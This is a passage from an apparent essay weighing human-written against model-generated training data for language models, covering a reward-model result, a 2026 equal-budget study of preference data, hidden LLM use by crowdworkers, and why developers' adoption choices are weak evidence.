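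The best evidence in these reports for the value of human work concerns preference judgements. NVIDIA used 10,000 human-rated examples to train a reward model that scores answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87 per cent of the time. A language model prompted to judge them did so 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. NVIDIA then used the reward model to filter its synthetic conversations and rank its preference data, so a small amount of human judgement affected very many model-written answers. Current models are probably better judges than those of 2024, so the gap may have narrowed.

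### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, a factor most comparisons leave out. It did not test purpose-written demonstrations, so its results are only indirect evidence about who should write answers.

The researchers estimated that a human-labelled example cost $1.30, based on the cost of an earlier crowdworker project. For the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote conversations with two possible final answers, and Qwen3 32B voted 32 times on which was better. This cost about 1 cent per example for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarising. For helpfulness, $400 therefore bought 307 human examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones. The researchers fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then used direct preference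 optimization on the pairs. Another model judged how often the fine-tuned models' answers beat a reference answer.

On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data reached high win rates at budgets of $200 to $400, then levelled off. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human source, stayed close to their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 two of the three beat the best synthetic result. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that human data needed roughly a hundred times the budget to catch up. That ratio seems too high, since $13,000 is 33 to 65 times $200 to $400. It is also uncertain, because they tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, and human data could have caught up well below $13,000.

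On summarising, human data never caught up, and small amounts made one model worse. These are the win rates for Qwen2.5 7B after training on human data:

| Human examples | Estimated cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The researchers suggest that a small dataset can disrupt a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. This isn't true of every small human-written dataset. PALMS and LIMA had good results with 80 and 1,000 demonstrations, though their researchers had chosen or commissioned these carefully.

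The quality of human data also varied a lot. One widely used source, Stanford Human Preferences, uses the scores of Reddit comments as a measure of people's preferences. Training on it made all three models worse, even after the researchers kept only well-structured forums and clear differences in score. People wrote its answers, whereas HelpSteer3 contains responses from AI assistants. But the commenters were writing for a forum, where a joke can earn a high score, and were not trying to show how an assistant should reply. The result is a reason to avoid using human text indiscriminately, but it is little evidence about commissioned answers.

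Models trained on both kinds of data, with 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget spent on human examples, usually did worse than models trained on the better kind alone. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test whether a few human examples, chosen to cover gaps in the synthetic data, would do better.

The comparison may slightly favour synthetic data, because a language model chose the preferred synthetic answers and another language model judged the results. The judge agreed with one human rater on 72 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and with another on 76 per cent, and the two raters agreed with each other on 80 per cent, so any bias is probably modest. The price of a cent also leaves out what other developers spent building Tülu 3 and Qwen3.

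The price difference would probably be larger for written answers. If an answer took half an hour and the writer earned $20 an hour, it would cost $10, as much as about 1,000 of these synthetic examples. At that rate, 500 answers, the number that was enough to make LLaMA much safer on direct requests, would cost $5,000. A large developer could easily afford that, though cost is a reason to avoid collecting millions of human-written safety answers.

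### Whether people wrote the "human" answers

Workers paid per answer can earn more by having a model write their answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded the workers' keystrokes, which can show whether someone typed a summary or pasted it in, and trained a classifier to recognise model-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

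The study was small, and summaries are easy to delegate to a model. Annotation firms can screen their writers and watch them work, so the share of model-written answers in the data that large developers buy could be much lower. It could also be higher now, since models have become far better at writing answers that pass checks. The firms are best placed to measure this, but they sell human writing, so they have little reason to publish a high figure.

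Annotators sometimes use a model as part of the job. When Meta collected preference data for Llama 3, annotators could improve the preferred answer by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. An answer the model revised this way reflects the annotator's judgement but may contain none of their wording.

Hidden model use would usually make a comparison between human and synthetic answers look closer than it really is. Suppose a model scores $H$ after training on answers that people really wrote and $M$ after training on the researchers' model-written answers. Let $s$ be the share of the "human" set that workers secretly generated, and $W$ the score that training on those answers alone would give. If the effects simply average, the measured advantage of the human set is

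$$D = (1-s)(H-M) + s(W-M)$$

If the workers used a model as good as the researchers', $W$ equals $M$ and the second term disappears. With 40 per cent hidden use, a true human advantage or disadvantage of 10 points would then appear as 6. If the workers used a worse model, with $W$ 10 points below $M$, a true advantage of 10 points would shrink to 2. If they used a better model, the "human" set could score higher even if real human answers were no better. Training effects don't average this neatly, so the formula shows only the likely direction of the error.

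This problem can't explain the poor results of human solutions to grade-school mathematics in Ren and colleagues' experiments, because people wrote those solutions before ChatGPT existed. The answers for PALMS and InstructGPT also predate ChatGPT. Researchers running a new study should keep keystroke logs or edit histories. They could also check for supposedly human answers with unusually low perplexity, although this would sometimes flag a person who writes plainly.

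### Why adoption is weak evidence

Developers test different data mixtures, so they probably would have stopped using model-written answers if those had made their models much worse. But the reasons they give for using them are mostly cost and speed. NVIDIA calls collecting data from people time-consuming and costly, and Ling's developers also mention the expense and a shrinking supply. Meta accepts that intensive human annotation could in theory fix Llama 3's programming faults, but points out that synthetic data is cheaper, easier to scale and not limited by what annotators know. It also found it impractical to have people read long documents. These reasons could all hold even if human-written answers produced a somewhat better model.

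Meta's decision to keep buying human-written safety answers for Llama 3 is equally weak evidence for the other side. Its models may not yet have been good enough to apply a subtle policy, or the company may already have had vendors and guidelines in place.

A company that has found a valuable kind of human data has a reason not to tell its competitors, and one that trains on answers from a rival's model may prefer not to say so. The published record could therefore understate the use of either kind of data. The most precise figures come from 2024, from companies that released their models' weights and had less to keep secret.
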